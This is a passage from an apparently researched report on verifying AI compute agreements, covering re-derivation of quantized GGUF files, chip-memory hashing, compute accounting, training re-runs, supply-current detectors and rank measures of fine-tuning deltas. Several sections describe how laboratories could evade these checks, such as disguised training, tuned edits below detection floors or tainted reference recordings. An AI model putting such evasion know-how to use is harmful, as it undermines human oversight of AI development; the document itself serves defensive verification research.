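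One altered weight would change the hash just as a month of training would, however carefully somebody placed the changes. The inspector therefore doesn't need a threshold for a suspicious residual or a theory of what training looks like. The check also works for GPTQ, which legitimately rounds some weights to a value other than the nearest one, because a faithful second run would round them the same way.

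Repeating a quantization takes little computing power. Liu and Tsai worked with models of up to 14 billion weights on one Apple computer and one ordinary workstation.

All of this depends on the honest output being unique. In the notation T(X; E), where X stands for the weights, recipe and other inputs and E for the computing environment, the set

{T(X; E) : E is an environment the inspector must allow}

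has to contain exactly one file. The inspector can get there by copying the laboratory's environment exactly, or by using settings under which all the allowed environments agree. If the set has a few known members, the inspector can also compute each of them and accept B if it matches one.

### What the laboratory has to declare

For a GGUF file, a complete declaration would cover six things:

- the source weights, meaning the exact file that went into the quantizer
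- the recipe, which gives the number format of each tensor (a matrix or a shorter list of weights)
- the calibration data, and the statistics that the software computed from them
- the version of the quantization software
- the build settings, including the compiler, the type of processor and the options for floating-point arithmetic
- the parts of the file that are not weights, such as the tokenizer

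Publishers of GGUF files usually convert the developer's checkpoint to a 16-bit GGUF file and then quantize that file, so an inspector who holds the original checkpoint has to repeat both steps. Liu and Tsai tried the conversion for one model with 1.5 billion weights and reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly.

A declaration that only names the calibration text may also be too vague. *REAL-Q* (2026) describes a quantizer based on gradient descent in which the only random step is choosing passages from a standard text collection. Five different draws changed the compressed model's quality score by less than 1 per cent, so a quality test would be a poor way to identify the passages the laboratory used. The declaration would need to include the passages or the random seed that selected them.

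Existing proposals for recording a model's history require less than this. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, proposes a signed record for every quantized model. The record contains hashes of the source weights, the output and the quantization program, but has no field for calibration data or build settings. An inspector can use the hash to identify the program, but not to build an equivalent on another type of machine. The record also lists the largest and average rounding error in each layer, and verifiers are supposed to reject files whose errors are too high. This is another threshold, so changes small enough to stay below it would pass.

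### How fused arithmetic changes a file

Build settings matter because different machines may round at different points in a calculation. The most important case for GGUF files is the fused multiply-add. GNU's *Fused Multiply-Add* defines it as computing x × y + z with an exact product and rounding once, at the end. Without the fused instruction, the processor rounds the product and then the sum.

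Suppose a machine rounds to three significant digits. The exact product of 1.23 and 4.57 is 5.6211. Subtracting 5.61 before rounding gives 0.0111, but rounding the product to 5.62 first gives 0.0100. Real processors keep far more digits, so the discrepancy is usually tiny.

It can still change a quantized file, because it can affect the search for each block's scale. When two candidate scales are almost tied for the lowest rounding error, a difference in the last digit can decide which one wins. Suppose one machine chooses a scale of 0.0200 and another chooses 0.0203:

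| Original weight | Scale 0.0200 | Scale 0.0203 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.113 | code 6, stored as 0.1200 | code 6, stored as 0.1218 |
| 0.0303 | code 2, stored as 0.0400 | code 1, stored as 0.0203 |

The first weight changes slightly, while the second, which was close to the boundary between two codes, changes by about a whole step. Both files are genuine compressions of the same model.

Liu and Tsai tested this by running llama.cpp on two machines, one with an Arm processor and one with an x86 processor, the two main families. They quantized one model into four formats and repeated each run ten times. The same program on the same machine always produced the same file. The two machines produced different files for three of the four formats, and all the differences were in the weights. The exception was an 8-bit format that needs no search for a scale.

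The mismatch comes from different default settings. According to Arm's *Precision and floating-point instruction considerations*, compilers may use fused instructions by default on Arm but not on x86. The compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` prevents the fusing, and when Liu and Tsai used it on both machines, all four formats matched exactly. The option had a negligible effect on quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with it and 10.744 without it. An earlier proposal to the llama.cpp project described the same problem and remedy, but the project had not adopted it as of September 2026.

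Defaults also change over time. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* reports that after version 14 of Apple's compiler started fusing by default, reorganising a speech codec's code changed its output when it should not have. The first remedy listed is the same compiler option. A declaration that named only the processor and the quantization software would not have shown the change in the compiler's default.

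### The census and the trial

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai checked whether the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face published enough information for an outsider to re-derive a file. Two repositories contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information.

In 148 of the 198 cases, the source weights and any calibration statistics were publicly available, under a generous rule that accepts the declared base model's weights. The build environment was missing in every case. GGUF has no field for it, and 19 of the publishers' model descriptions included the llama.cpp version, but none included the compiler, the processor or the setting for fused arithmetic.

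The census count of zero has limited relevance to an inspection, because these publishers had no duty to disclose anything. An agreement could require laboratories to keep a record each time they compress a model. It matters more whether re-derivation works once that information is available.

To find out, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files that one publisher had made from four Qwen models, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file for each. They first used only what the publisher's descriptions disclosed, then added the recipe stored in each file's header. On the x86 machine, these were the numbers of tensors that matched:

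| File | Published description only | With the actual recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | no change |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
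| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 of 339 | not needed |

The descriptions had omitted two facts. The first was the recipe, for which the publisher had used a standard preset's name while giving some tensors a more precise format than the preset does. The second was the setting for fused arithmetic, which mattered on Arm but not on x86, where fusing was off by default. With both facts supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on Arm. The researchers also reproduced all 23 published quantized versions of the smallest model on x86. A 4-bit file of one of IBM's Granite models went from 263 matching tensors out of 363 to a complete match.

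On Arm, two of the 8-bit files did not match byte for byte because each had one tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two kinds of processor stored with different codes. The codes stood for the same numbers, so an inspector who also compared the decoded weights would have seen that nothing was wrong.

The 4-bit file of the 7-billion-weight model is harder to check. The older version of llama.cpp that produced it adapted to the processor of the computer it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched only about half of the tensors. Nothing suggests that the publisher tampered with the file, but re-derivation can't rule out tampering. Records made at the time of compression would probably have settled the question, so an agreement would need to require them from the start.

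The trial also shows how the check could lead to false accusations. With only the published descriptions, all four 4-bit files failed, but three of them turned out to be legitimate. A mismatch shows only that the declared operation, as the inspector carried it out, did not produce B, so an inspector would have to ask for missing settings before concluding that anyone had trained the model.

Giving the laboratory a second chance to explain a mismatch would create little opportunity for cheating. Each combination of software version, compiler and processor produces one particular file, and there is practically no chance that any of these files would match a model that had undergone a month of training. The calibration data leave more opportunity, because a laboratory can choose them much more freely.

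### Calibration statistics

GGUF quantizers read their calibration statistics from a file called an importance matrix. The publisher of the Qwen files had released these statistics and the text used to compute them, and the trial used the statistics unchanged.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recompute the statistics for the smallest model from the same text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.0055 per cent, and results from the researchers' own two machines differed by about 0.0022 per cent. Yet quantizing the model with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of its 335 tensors. Turning off fused arithmetic did not help.

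They conclude that the publisher has to supply the exact statistics and commit to them with a hash. This makes re-derivation possible again, but an inspector would then rely on a file from the laboratory under inspection. Because honest differences are small, the inspector could partly remedy this by recomputing the statistics and comparing them with the declared ones. A discrepancy of several per cent would need an explanation. This comparison would require a threshold, unlike the comparison of hashes.

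Exact recomputation may be possible with better records. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, MIRI researcher Cankaya (2026) studied the ordinary running of language models on NVIDIA chips, which has a reputation for giving slightly different results each time. Most of the variation disappeared once the hardware model, the weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the number of inputs processed together were fixed. Two chips of the same type in different data centres gave identical results. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several types of chip on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip.

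Calibration statistics are sums over intermediate values of this kind, so a laboratory that recorded those details should be able to make the statistics reproducible. But Cankaya did not test calibration, and Liu and Tsai tested it only on ordinary processors, so this remains a reasonable guess.

### Quantizers that run on GPUs

llama.cpp quantizes models on ordinary processors. GPTQ and several other popular methods usually run on GPUs, which Liu and Tsai did not test, and they warn that such methods may not give a unique output.

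GPUs split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition affects the rounding, as NVIDIA explains in its guide to floating-point arithmetic. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. The problem is worse for GPTQ, where each rounding error changes the weights not yet rounded, so one early difference can affect many later rounding choices.

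*SHq* includes a small test of this, in which GPTQ compressed Qwen3-8B to 3 bits. A second run with the same code, inputs and type of GPU reproduced every weight, even a week later. Switching to another type of GPU changed 41 to 42 per cent of the weights, as did keeping the same type and changing only the order of the sums. The resulting models were nearly equal in quality.

So re-derivation seems to work for GPTQ if the inspector has the right kind of GPU and knows every setting that affects the order of the sums, though the evidence is only a few runs with one model. Without the right hardware, the comparison would be nearly useless, because a mismatch in two fifths of the weights could hide almost any change.

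### When honest results differ

If the inspector can't reproduce the environment exactly, an honest file will differ from the inspector's own. The inspector then has to judge whether the differences look like rounding or like tampering. Liu and Tsai measured how well this judgment works for GGUF files of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

They expressed each change as a fraction of σ, the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. For the 4-bit format, fused arithmetic changed about 0.22 per cent of the weights, by a median of 0.014σ. To imitate tampering, they picked weights at random and moved each one's code up or down by one step, which changed the weights by a median of 0.27σ, nearly twenty times as much. A weight in a 4-bit file can't change by a small fraction of a step unless the scale of its whole block changes, so the effects of fused arithmetic are fairly easy to tell apart from these edits.

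The test counts the weights in each tensor that differ by more than 0.1σ. In a tensor of 10 million weights, fused arithmetic would typically cause about 1,800 to exceed that threshold. Editing 0.02 per cent of the weights adds nearly 2,000 more, roughly doubling the count. That percentage was the detection floor, the smallest share of edited weights at which the test almost perfectly separated edited tensors from unedited ones.

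The smallest detectable edit is larger when the inspector knows less about the environment. With some other pairs of environments, honest files differed by more than 0.1σ in 0.13 to 0.19 per cent of their weights. To allow for all of these pairs, an inspector would have to tolerate up to 19,000 such weights in every 10 million, and an extra 2,000 would no longer stand out. A rule for the whole model that raised no false alarms on these pairs could reliably detect only edits to at least 0.2 per cent of the weights. Allowing for more environments would raise that minimum further.

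The model has about 1.1 billion weights in this 4-bit format, so a floor of 0.2 per cent leaves room for about 2.2 million edits. A simple calculation that goes beyond the study turns this into an amount of information. If somebody can choose which fraction p of N weights to edit, the choice of positions can carry at most about

N × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

For N = 1.1 billion and p = 0.002, that is about 23 million bits, or just under 3 megabytes. With the lower floor of 0.02 per cent, it is about 3 million bits. These figures are upper limits on the information the positions could hold, but they don't measure how much skill a model could acquire through so few edits.

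The floors also apply only to edits at random positions, and training does not choose positions at random. Liu and Tsai did not test the method on models that had been trained further. They found that someone who chooses edits with the tests in mind can evade them, so they recommend exact re-derivation and treat the statistics only as a measure of the risk.

An inspector may be able to take a middle course between demanding an exact match and counting differences. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which deals with databases of text converted into compressed lists of numbers, proposes that a verifier recompute the numbers and compare the codes, with a narrow guard band for cases too close to call. For weights compressed with a step of 0.02, for example, the boundary between codes 1 and 2 is at 0.03. If honest runs on different machines never differ by more than 0.0001, the inspector could accept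 either code for a weight between 0.0299 and 0.0301 and require an exact match otherwise. Only about 1 per cent of evenly spread weights would fall within such a band.

Applying this to GGUF files would take more work, because honest runs on different machines differ mainly in the scale, and changing the scale moves all the boundaries in a block together. The inspector would have to accept any scale nearly tied for the best and then check the block's codes against it. This would still be much stricter than counting differences across a whole tensor, but someone would have to test it on real models first.

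### Re-deriving only a sample

An inspectorate with thousands of files might prefer to check only some of the blocks in each. The reasoning comes from cloud storage. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) showed how a customer could check that a server still held a file by asking about random pieces of it.

If m of a file's N blocks have changed and the inspector re-derives k blocks at random, the probability of finding at least one changed block is

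P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. A 95 per cent chance of detection therefore takes about 3N/m blocks. To catch 100 altered blocks in a million, the inspector has to re-derive about 30,000.

| Altered blocks in a million | Blocks to re-derive for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 30,000 |
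| 1 | 950,000 |

Liu and Tsai see little value in sampling because it saves almost no work against an attacker who changes very few weights, which is the case that worries them. They also point out that a user would have to download all the source weights to check that the sampled ones were genuine. An inspectorate that already holds A wouldn't need to download them. The first objection is also less serious if the concern is a substantial training run, which would probably alter far more than 100 blocks in a million.

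Sampling still requires the declared operation to have only one possible output, since otherwise an honest run could also produce a mismatch. It works best when the software quantizes each block separately, as llama.cpp does. In GPTQ, the result for one block depends on errors carried over from earlier blocks, so the inspector would have to repeat much more of the calculation.

### What a match certifies

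An exact match shows only that the declared inputs produce the observed file. It does not show that the source weights are genuine or that the calibration data are harmless. If a laboratory picked unusual data to steer the rounding, a rerun with the same data would reproduce the result. Liu and Tsai say their method offers no protection against this beyond establishing which data the publisher used.

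The same logic should extend to other deterministic operations. Pruning weights by size is easy to repeat. So is a merge if the inspector has all the source models, though these may contain undeclared training.

The evidence covers a narrower range of cases than the argument does. All the files in the study came from the Qwen family except one Granite model, and one publisher had made all the files in the re-derivation trial. Where re-derivation is impossible, Liu and Tsai suggest using secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The hardware would have to be in use during the compression, because it can't later certify a run it did not monitor.

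## The view that training must be checked while it happens

A third group of researchers thinks inspectors have to monitor the chips during training, because nobody can tell from the finished weights how much computing went into them.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early, detailed plan for monitoring training, and later reports built on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) worked out how rival states could check each other's large data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of a November 2024 report lists options including logging chips' work, re-running a fraction of it on trusted hardware, and classifying it by power draw. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules for data centres today, but probably could after a few years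 of serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to analyse confidential records.

### Why finished weights are not enough

The rules described earlier set their limits in compute, but a file of weights is the same size whether a laboratory spent 10²² or 10²⁴ operations on it. The size of the delta is also a poor guide to compute, since reinforcement learning can use a lot of it and change the weights very little. An inspector needs a record of the training run to tell whether it was large or small because, as Shavit points out, even a genuine piece of a model captured in the middle of training doesn't show this.

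A laboratory could also give the inspector a parent model and a genuine 4-bit copy of it, which would match, while training a third model in another building and never handing it over.

Distilled models create a different problem because they inherit no weights from the model they imitate. If a laboratory declares a distilled model as entirely new and understates the compute, the inspector has no parent model to compare it with.

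### Finding a run in the chips' memory

While a large model trains, each chip must hold a piece of its weights in memory. Under Shavit's plan, software built into every chip would interrupt the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and store a hash of the piece in its memory. The laboratory would keep the piece and a record of the training run that produced it. Inspectors would later select chips at random, read the stored hashes, and ask for the record behind each one.

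If a share q of the chips hold a hash from a forbidden run, inspectors who check s chips find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ˢ. The share is

q = H / (aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

where H is the size of the run in operations, a is the number of operations a chip can do per day, T is the length of the inspection period in days, C is the number of chips, and f is the number of hashes a chip stores per day. The first factor is the share of chips that the run needs, and the second is the chance that a chip stored a hash during that time. For a run of 10²⁵ operations over 30 days, in a stock of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, the factors are about 3.8 and 95 per cent. Inspectors then have to check about 63 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of finding the run.

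The first three rows below come from Shavit, and the last applies the same formula to the draft treaty's ceiling for post-training:

| Size of run (operations) | Chips to inspect per year, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 |
| 10²³ | about 76,000 |

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the listed size, because a hash stored before the run passes that size is not evidence of a violation. For runs of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover the world's chips, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Checking for a forbidden fine-tune would take far more work, and Shavit says the plan does not cover small-scale training, which includes much fine-tuning.

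### Accounting for a data centre's time

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that the declared jobs are what the laboratory claims and that the chips did nothing else. For the second task, they propose compute accounting, in which the declared jobs have to add up to all the computing the data centre did.

In the simplest version, electricity meters show how many hours the chips were active. Inspectors then work out how many of those hours the declared jobs needed:

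chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 chips for 30 days (720,000 chip-hours), and each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The laboratory declares jobs totalling 9 × 10²³ operations. At 50 per cent utilisation, these jobs take 500,000 chip-hours, leaving 220,000 chip-hours unexplained. At the same utilisation, the chips could have done about 4 × 10²³ more operations in those hours, four times the treaty's ceiling for post-training.

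But the laboratory's software may be slow. At 35 per cent utilisation, the declared jobs take about 714,000 chip-hours, which leaves almost none unaccounted for. Utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume an efficient rate and help honest laboratories reach it.

Another version estimates the number of operations from the power draw. This is difficult because different operations use different amounts of energy and training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A third version compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern each declared job should produce. In all three, a laboratory could try to hide undeclared work by exaggerating its declared work, so inspectors would need to look for duplicate jobs and for code that does pointless calculations.

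Baker and colleagues say that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. For fine-tuning, even a small fraction may be too much. At 50 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of the chips in the example would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. The treaty's ceiling for post-training is less than 0.1 per cent of that, and no method of estimating utilisation is likely to be that precise.

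### Re-running parts of a training job

Compute accounting relies on the declarations, and inspectors can test those by repeating some of the work. Shavit adapts a method known as proof of learning, which its inventors designed for ownership disputes. It works as follows:

1. The laboratory keeps a transcript of each job, containing the settings, the data in the order of use, and a checkpoint every k steps. It gives the inspectors hashes of all this.
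2. The inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Starting from the earlier checkpoint of each pair, a computer that both sides trust repeats the k steps on the recorded data.
4. The inspectors compare the result W′ with the recorded checkpoint W and accept the segment if ‖W − W′‖ < ε.

The left side of the last line is the overall distance between the two sets of weights, and ε allows for differences between machines.

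Researchers have forged transcripts that pass the original version of this test. Inspectors can make forgery harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order, both generated in a way they can check. They can also measure how far the weights move in each segment, since an abrupt jump may mean that someone joined the records of two different jobs. Baker and colleagues consider these defences strong, but they acknowledge that experiments have been limited and that new attacks remain possible. Reinforcement learning is particularly difficult to check because the model generates its training data during training, so the laboratory can't fix the data or their order in advance.

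The allowance ε is also a weakness, because a change smaller than ε would pass. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to do without it. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need, then round the result of each layer. This removes most of the differences between their machines' results, except where a value lies almost halfway between two rounded values.

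Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to three decimals. The trainer's machine gives 0.12349, which rounds to 0.123, and the auditor's gives 0.12351, which rounds to 0.124. To make the results match, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. Copying every rounding direction, however, would create new mismatches. If the trainer had 0.12301 and the auditor had 0.12299, both would already round to 0.123, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 0.122. The trainer therefore records a direction only when a value is far enough from its rounded value.

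With these records, three types of NVIDIA chip produced exactly the same weights when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step. Exact matching also helps the two sides find where their training runs first differ. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a tree, and they halve the search range with each comparison, so finding the first mismatch among a thousand checkpoints takes about ten comparisons.

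The slowdown was modest, with training taking 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. Storage is a greater obstacle. The GPT-2 records took up about 20 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens, so a billion tokens would need about 40 terabytes, even for such a small model. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across many chips, which every large model needs, to future work.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE handles larger models by dividing the job into blocks, each of which might cover 4 layers of the model over 16 training steps. The company stores and hashes the values that enter and leave each block, and a protected area of an ordinary processor can later repeat any block without loading the whole model. The values leaving one block must be the ones that enter the next,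 so checking every block would check the whole job.

With blocks of this size, fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights took 11 per cent longer, and checking one block took about two minutes. The company had to store about 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. If it had tampered with 100 blocks out of 1,000, a customer who checked ten at random would have a 65 per cent chance of noticing. AFTUNE checks that recalculated values match within a tolerance, whereas Srivastava and colleagues achieved an exact match.

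A customer of AFTUNE supplies the data and settings, and so knows which job the company should have run. An inspector knows only what the laboratory declared, and a perfect transcript of one job doesn't rule out another job on other chips. Inspectors therefore have to combine re-running segments with compute accounting.

### Confirming which model users receive

A laboratory could train a model under full supervision, register it, and then serve its users a different one. Bit-exact recomputation, which Cankaya tested on ordinary model use, could reveal the switch. For each batch of requests, the laboratory would record the conditions needed to reproduce the result, including the exact weights in the compressed format it uses for serving. It would also store a hash of some values from the model's last layer. The inspector would pick requests at random, run them through the registered weights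 under the recorded conditions, and compare the hashes. If the laboratory had used other weights, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

Suppose the laboratory answered one request in a thousand with an undeclared model. A sample of 3,200 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those answers. By Cankaya's estimates, a few dozen ordinary processors could recompute such a sample in a day, even if they had to imitate the AI chips in software.

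Some software for compressed models would make this checking harder, because certain routines add numbers in whatever order they become available, so the rounding changes from run to run. In Cankaya's tests, a model compressed with GPTQ gave varying results with one of these routines but identical results with a different kind. An agreement could require the reproducible routine. Cankaya did not test training, which can involve order-dependent routines at several points.

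### Detecting training from supply current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested how much an inspector can learn without seeing any code, data or weights. A sensor on a power cable recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 chip while the chip trained a small language model, ran it as if for users, did unrelated calculations, or stood idle.

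A classifier can be fitted to examples of such recordings to distinguish training from other work. According to Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp had already done this earlier in 2026 and reached 97 per cent accuracy on families of models that their classifier had not seen before. When training was disguised in one unfamiliar way, the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, though a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

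Kimpson instead fitted a detector only to the declared work, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Many of those windows came from recordings made during development, so a separate test day provides better evidence. On that day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

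The method depends on an honest reference recording. If a laboratory trains a model while inspectors record what is supposed to be declared work, the detector may accept training from then on, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test whether the alarm still goes off by running their own training jobs, chosen to closely resemble the declared work. The alarm also doesn't show that anyone trained a model, since it was on for nearly the whole time the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

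These results are impressive for a single sensor, but they come from one chip and a model with 168 million weights. Kimpson did not test the case where a laboratory adapts its disguise to the detector, as a state trying to evade an agreement would.

### The advantages of a stored checkpoint

Someone who compares weights could reply that all these methods need access before training begins, because the sensors must already be in place and the laboratory must already be keeping its transcripts. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. MIRI concedes that indirect methods are hard to secure against deliberate cheating.

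Monitoring also misses sites that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues would look for these by tracking chips from the factory onwards, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. None of this helps with training that took place before monitoring began, because inspectors can't create a transcript of a 2025 fine-tune now if nobody kept one at the time.

Inspectors can examine a checkpoint many years after the laboratory made it, with methods that did not exist at the time. They could also preserve transcripts for later analysis, but only for jobs that somebody recorded as they ran.

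This reply is strong for models that an inspector already has. It does little against a model trained at a secret site, unless the laboratory deploys it or somebody leaks it. Weight comparison and monitoring both fail if the chips and the resulting model file stay hidden.

### Where monitoring needs weight comparison

Monitoring already relies on comparing weights in several ways. Inspectors compare two checkpoints as the last step of re-running a segment, and they look for abrupt changes between checkpoints to find spliced transcripts. Shavit's rule requires training to start from random weights, which a fine-tune can't do, so inspectors have to match its starting checkpoint to a register of hashes. Otherwise the laboratory could leave earlier training out of the transcript.

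The need to check training while it happens is greatest when a monitored site declares a job as compression. Suppose 500 of the chips in the accounting example spend an hour on what the laboratory says is compression of a model with 70 billion weights. At 50 per cent utilisation, they could do 9 × 10²⁰ operations, enough to fine-tune the model on about 2 billion tokens. About eleven such hours would reach the amount of computation at which the draft treaty requires monitoring.

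Counting chip-hours won't show what the job did, because the laboratory has already declared the hour it used. The count might show that the job took longer than plain rounding should, but a quantizer that searches for good settings can legitimately take much longer. A current sensor might distinguish training from plain rounding, but some quantizers use gradient descent, as training does, and their current would probably look similar. Kimpson recorded no compression jobs. So the inspector has to examine the output, preferably by repeating the declared compression on the registered parent.

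Compression also leaves a gap between verifying the training and verifying what users receive. An inspector might verify a training transcript that ends with a BF16 checkpoint, then confirm by bit-exact recomputation that users' answers come from a particular 4-bit file. Neither check establishes that the 4-bit file came from the BF16 checkpoint with no training in between. Unless trusted hardware monitored the conversion, the inspector has to re-derive the file or, where that is impossible, look for signs of training in the residual.

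## Does fine-tuning leave a mark of its own?

A residual can help identify fine-tuning only if training changes the weights differently from rounding and merging. Two common descriptions of the difference are that fine-tuning changes each matrix in only a few directions (a low-rank delta) and that it changes only a few of the weights (a sparse delta). Researchers have measured both effects, but the results depend so much on how a developer trained and stored the model that neither works as a test on its own.

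### Counting directions

Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, or directions, each with a strength called its singular value. A matrix with 896 rows and 896 columns has 896 singular values, and its rank is the number that aren't zero. The delta of an ordinary fine-tune almost always has full rank, because even its smallest singular values are slightly above zero, so researchers use less strict measures.

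The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1 per cent of the largest. The stable rank adds up the squares of all the singular values and divides by the square of the largest:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

The number of singular values above the threshold and the stable rank can differ widely for the same matrix. Suppose a delta has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, all above the threshold. The count is 100, but the stable rank is (100 + 99) / 100, or about 2, because one of the 100 directions accounts for about half of the delta's total squared size.

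Altaf argues that such numbers mean little until somebody compares them with the same measure on random noise. For a matrix of noise with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix, this simplifies to n/4, so noise in an 896 by 896 matrix has a stable rank of about 224, a quarter of the maximum. For a 4,864 by 896 matrix, the formula gives about 439, or 49 per cent of the maximum.

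To see where real training falls, Altaf fine-tuned the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions with answers. Other copies of the same base model learned from Wikipedia articles, Python code, or Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, with the same settings and the same amount of text. The first two columns of figures below are shares of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the model's 168 matrices:

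| Matrix | Threshold count | Stable rank | Squared size in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta from instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Delta from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Delta from code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Delta from scrambled text | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| The base model's own weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The instruction delta is almost indistinguishable from noise by a count of its directions, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower. It has a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones, so it is neither low-rank nor random.

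The training content had little effect on these figures. Deltas from training on instructions, Wikipedia or code had almost the same stable rank, and repeating each run with a different random seed and data sample changed little. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the three differed more clearly, but the instruction delta's stable rank was between the other two. Scrambled text, which teaches a model little beyond how common each word is, gave the most concentrated delta on both models. Altaf tested one explanation, which failed, and leaves the result unexplained.

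Altaf saw the same with preference training, where the model learns to favour the better of two answers. In a control run, the labels "better" and "worse" were swapped in a random half of the pairs. The properly trained model preferred the better answer in 65 per cent of new cases, and the control did so in 51 per cent, which is about chance. Yet their stable ranks were similar, at 5.3 and 5.5 per cent. A concentrated delta therefore suggests that somebody ran a training program, whether or not the model learned anything. This is less of a drawback for an inspector than for a researcher, because the draft treaty counts computation rather than what the model learned.

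A bigger drawback is that training produces such a wide range of stable ranks. Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models, and their deltas had stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than noise. The official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B was the closest to noise, at 28 per cent of the maximum. The difference between two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints had almost the same stable rank as a real fine-tune, so a low value can occur even when neither model descends from the other.

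The inspector also needs the parent for any of this to work. Altaf found that official post-training changed the effective rank, a related measure, of Qwen3-0.6B's full weight matrices by only 0.13 per cent. Adding random noise of the same size as the real update changed it by 0.5 per cent and cut the base model's score on a test of school mathematics from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. Effective rank therefore barely changes whether an update makes a working assistant or ruins the model.

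### The exception of LoRA

LoRA deltas are low-rank before rounding because each is the product of two thin matrices. With a rank of 16, the delta of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values out of 4,096, however long the training lasts.

The errors from rounding to BF16 share no pattern, so they add a little strength to every direction and raise the exact rank to the maximum. The original 16 directions are still easy to see, though. Suppose the update is 1 per cent of the size of the weights (taking a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and spreads evenly over its 16 directions. Each direction has a singular value of 0.25 per cent of the matrix's size. The BF16 rounding errors total about 0.15 per cent, but they spread over thousands of directions, so none of their singular values should exceed about 0.005 per cent. An inspector who sorts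 the singular values would see 16 large ones and then a drop by a factor of about fifty. The threshold count would miss this drop and give a total of over a thousand directions.

Such a drop after a round number of directions is the most distinctive trace of training a delta can contain, and ordinary rounding would not produce it. But a laboratory could avoid it by training all the weights, as many do anyway. Coarser rounding also hides it. In Liu and Tsai's 4-bit files, one rounding step was about 0.27 standard deviations of the weights, which implies errors of roughly 8 per cent of the matrix's size. The largest singular value of those errors would be around 0.25 per cent of the matrix's size, as large as the LoRA directions in this example.

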